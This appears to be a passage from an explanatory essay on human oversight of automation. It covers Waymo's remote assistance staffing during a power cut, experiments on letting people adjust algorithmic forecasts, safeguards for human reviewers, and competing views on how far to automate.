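Most companies do not let remote staff drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based event response team, which deals with crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told the US Senate that its staff cannot control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according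 to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Advising a car puts fewer demands on the connection than driving it. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A worker can tolerate these delays when telling a waiting car which lane is closed, but not if they had to brake for a child.

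Bad advice from remote workers can still cause harm, so companies can't rely on the software to reject it. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

Remote staff have some advantages over the operator in the Uber test car. They respond to requests about particular problems, so they don't have to watch one road for hours in case something happens. Aurora restricts phones and irrelevant conversation in the room where they work, although their shifts last 12 hours. If nobody answers a request, its trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, which gives the worker time that the Uber operator did not have.

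#### When many cars need help at once

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio is hard to judge, because the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the seven companies would reveal how often their vehicles need help. The average number of busy workers is:

*busy workers = requests per hour × hours per request*

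Suppose each of the 3,000 cars sends one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 25 workers busy on average. If the requests are independent of each other, the number of busy workers will rarely exceed 40, so 70 workers are more than enough.

If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars send a request every ten minutes, total demand rises to 7,000 requests an hour, but 70 workers can answer only 4,200. After an hour, 2,800 requests would be waiting if every request stayed in the queue. In practice, a stopped car would probably send no new requests until it had an answer, but it would stand in the road while it waited.

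Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. SFCTA's account of a city hearing adds that Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

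Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxi stoppage during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the number of staff was only part of the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and extra staff can't help a car they can't reach. Stalled cars also blocked each other. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if staff handle each car as a separate case.

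The threshold rule also suggests letting cars cross more dark signals without confirmation during a power cut. A confirmation request is worthwhile when a mistake would be worse than taking up a person's time. During a power cut, however, a request also leaves the car waiting in a queue, possibly in front of an ambulance, so the best threshold is lower. Cars should also be able to leave the traffic lane without help. A fixed staffing ratio, such as the one California's legislators first proposed, addresses the size of the queue but not the reason so many cars join it.

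### Letting people adjust the machine

Distrust calls for a different kind of control, since the aim is to make people willing to use a machine that already works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested how much control people need. The study asked 288 participants to predict how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

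When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose to use the model, compared with 32 percent when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. In a second experiment with 816 people, the researchers varied the limit on adjustments.

| Adjustment allowed | Participants who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
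| Up to 10 points | 71% |

The two-point limit raised the share by 21 percentage points, although two points is much smaller than the model's average error. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because fewer of them relied on their own judgement instead of the model. In a further experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could change them. People therefore want some control over imperfect advice in general, not only advice from machines.

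Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. About 51 percent chose a model they could not change, and 74 percent chose one whose forecasts they could adjust by up to 50 bikes. Showing participants charts of how the model worked raised the share who chose it by less than four points, which could easily be chance. A company that wants people to use its software may therefore gain more by letting them adjust its output slightly than by explaining how it works.

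#### When control improves the result

Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations can make them more willing to use it but make their decisions less accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment with 292 people, who chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the algorithm's recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to step in when the recommendations were at their worst, and their decisions became less accurate overall.

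This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because the effect of allowing adjustments depends on how often people would use the model without them. Suppose a model's average error is 20 points and people's is 30, and adjustments add 1 point to the model's error. If being able to adjust the model raises its use from 50 to 75 percent, the average error falls from 25 points to about 23. If nearly everyone would have used the model anyway, allowing adjustments persuades few additional people to use it and mostly adds error.

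Control is most useful when the user knows something that is missing from the model's data. The manager of a bike-rental firm, for example, may know about a street festival. Without such knowledge, control mainly reassures the user. Bohlen and colleagues found that participants who could freely change a model's forecasts were off by 100 bikes on average, while the model was off by about 80. Even so, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

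#### Whether reassurance is honest

Reassurance can help by persuading people to use a better machine. It was also honest in these experiments, because the researchers told participants exactly how far they could change the forecasts. An unconnected emergency button in a driverless taxi would deceive passengers, and a passenger in real danger might waste time pressing it. A button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place gives the passenger real control, though less than a steering wheel would. It might satisfy some of the Americans who want to be able to take over a self-driving car, without letting them swerve into traffic.

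Even a real control can mislead people about how good the machine is. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify a model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, although the model was the same. This does little harm if the model deserves the trust, but a company could use the effect to sell a bad one. A company should therefore make sure that a system is good enough without the control, and should count the control as a safeguard only if tests show that people use it well.

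Empty reassurance is harder to justify when other people depend on it. A claimant who hears that an official reviewed a decision will reasonably assume that the official could have changed it. If the official had ten seconds and no access to the file, the agency has deceived the claimant. The agency would be more honest if it told the claimant that the decision was automatic and explained how to appeal.

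### Giving a supervisor or decision-maker a real job

When a system's safety is unproven, its design has to give the people supervising it time to respond and practice at catching failures. Drivers can need several seconds to take back control, so a car that can fail faster than that needs automatic protection for those seconds, such as emergency braking. Staged failures can keep supervisors alert and show how many they catch. Airports already do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that it was a test.

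The supervisor's work should also provide evidence about whether the role is still needed. If a company records each intervention and estimates what would have happened without it, as Waymo did, it learns how safely the machine operates alone and whether the supervisor's interventions help. The role can end when the machine passes the test of equivalent safety without a supervisor. It should change sooner if the supervisor turns out to cause more harm than they prevent.

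When the law requires a human reviewer, that reviewer needs protection from the machine's influence. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from what they believed was AI. Wrong advice made their judgements worse, particularly when they saw it before judging the case themselves. An agency could therefore require reviewers to record a decision and their reasons before they see the machine's answer.

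This makes a review about as slow as deciding the case by hand, so automation would save little on the cases the law covers. An agency that finds this too expensive can limit automation to decisions that need no review, but it shouldn't shorten reviews until nobody has time to disagree. It could check whether reviewers are still thinking for themselves by planting errors and correcting them before they affect anyone.

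If people object to full automation on principle, a person should make the decision and software should check it. Afroogh and colleagues call this adversarial AI. After a judge drafts a ruling, for example, software could point out a missed document or a similar case that ended differently, and the judge would reconsider and explain the outcome. This recovers some of the machine's accuracy while a person still answers for the decision. It also fits the finding that people are more open to AI that checks compliance with moral rules than to AI that makes moral decisions. But if the software gives too many warnings, the judge will either tire and give in or learn to ignore them, so the court should measure how often the warnings are correct.

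### Three views of how far to automate

Engineers and historians have proposed more general answers to how much a machine should do.

#### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex tasks that engineers do not yet understand well. He would give computers full control of predictable tasks, and leave people to do things they value mastering, such as playing the piano. Tasks can also move between these categories. For example, once engineers had standardised lift shafts, a computer could safely take over from the operator.

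He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and the company neither described it in the pilots' manual nor trained pilots to override it. To limit human control, airliners prevent pilots from using reverse thrust until sensors in the landing gear show that the aircraft is on the ground.

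His approach suits MASAI, where the radiologists had time to look, the relevant skills and the final decision. It describes supervision less well. Uber's test car had plenty of both qualities on paper, but that did not help while its operator was looking away. A designer therefore has to consider how much control the person will actually use, as well as how much the machine allows.

#### The cliff edge

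Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, object to having a machine do most of a task while a person stands by. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, people stay in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, at which point it takes over completely. They make exceptions for automating small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or exceed human abilities, such as controlling a car's traction.

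In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same technology to help the driver. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to keep a car at a set distance from the one in front. They suggest that the sensors could instead warn drivers when they are closing in too fast, which people find hard to judge. Drivers would stay alert and keep practising their skills. Young and Stanton give the same reply to the argument that imperfect self-driving cars could save many lives if regulators allowed them early.

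The principle fits cases like the Uber crash, in which a person must take over within seconds after hours of inactivity. But perfect reliability is too strict a condition. Waymo's cars still crash, but far less often than human drivers by the company's figures, and waiting for perfection would have meant more injuries. Young and Stanton also thought driving without a human fallback was probably several decades away. Cars that carry passengers without a driver arrived much sooner, although they don't fully meet Young and Stanton's definition because they have remote staff.

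Their claim that anything between human and machine control only causes problems is also too broad. MASAI shared the work between radiologists and software, and it improved on the usual arrangement. A radiologist can study a mammogram for as long as necessary and sees the next one regardless of how the software performs. Shared control is dangerous mainly when it involves sudden handovers, so a designer can often avoid the danger by removing the need for them.

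#### Full autonomy as the wrong goal

The historian of engineering David Mindell thinks that progress should lead to machines that people can trust and direct. He told Dizikes that engineers spent decades trying to build fully automatic submersibles, but that these work better when they communicate even a little with people. He describes airline pilots as the "glue" that holds imperfect systems together, because they constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. He would often aim for the "perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-level scale.

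This view fits exploration well. Scientists who send a vehicle to the sea floor don't know what they will find, and may want to change the plan when they see it. Better communication lets them do so. The view also fits a cockpit in which nobody has yet shown that software can replace all the small corrections a second pilot makes.

Mindell's argument fits repetitive work less well. Deep-sea missions are rare and expensive, so removing the operator saves little. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and paying a driver for each one would cost far more than employing 70 remote workers. Mindell also argued that people would be uncomfortable handing control of driving to a large, opaque company. Surveys suggest he was right, but the service has kept growing despite that discomfort.
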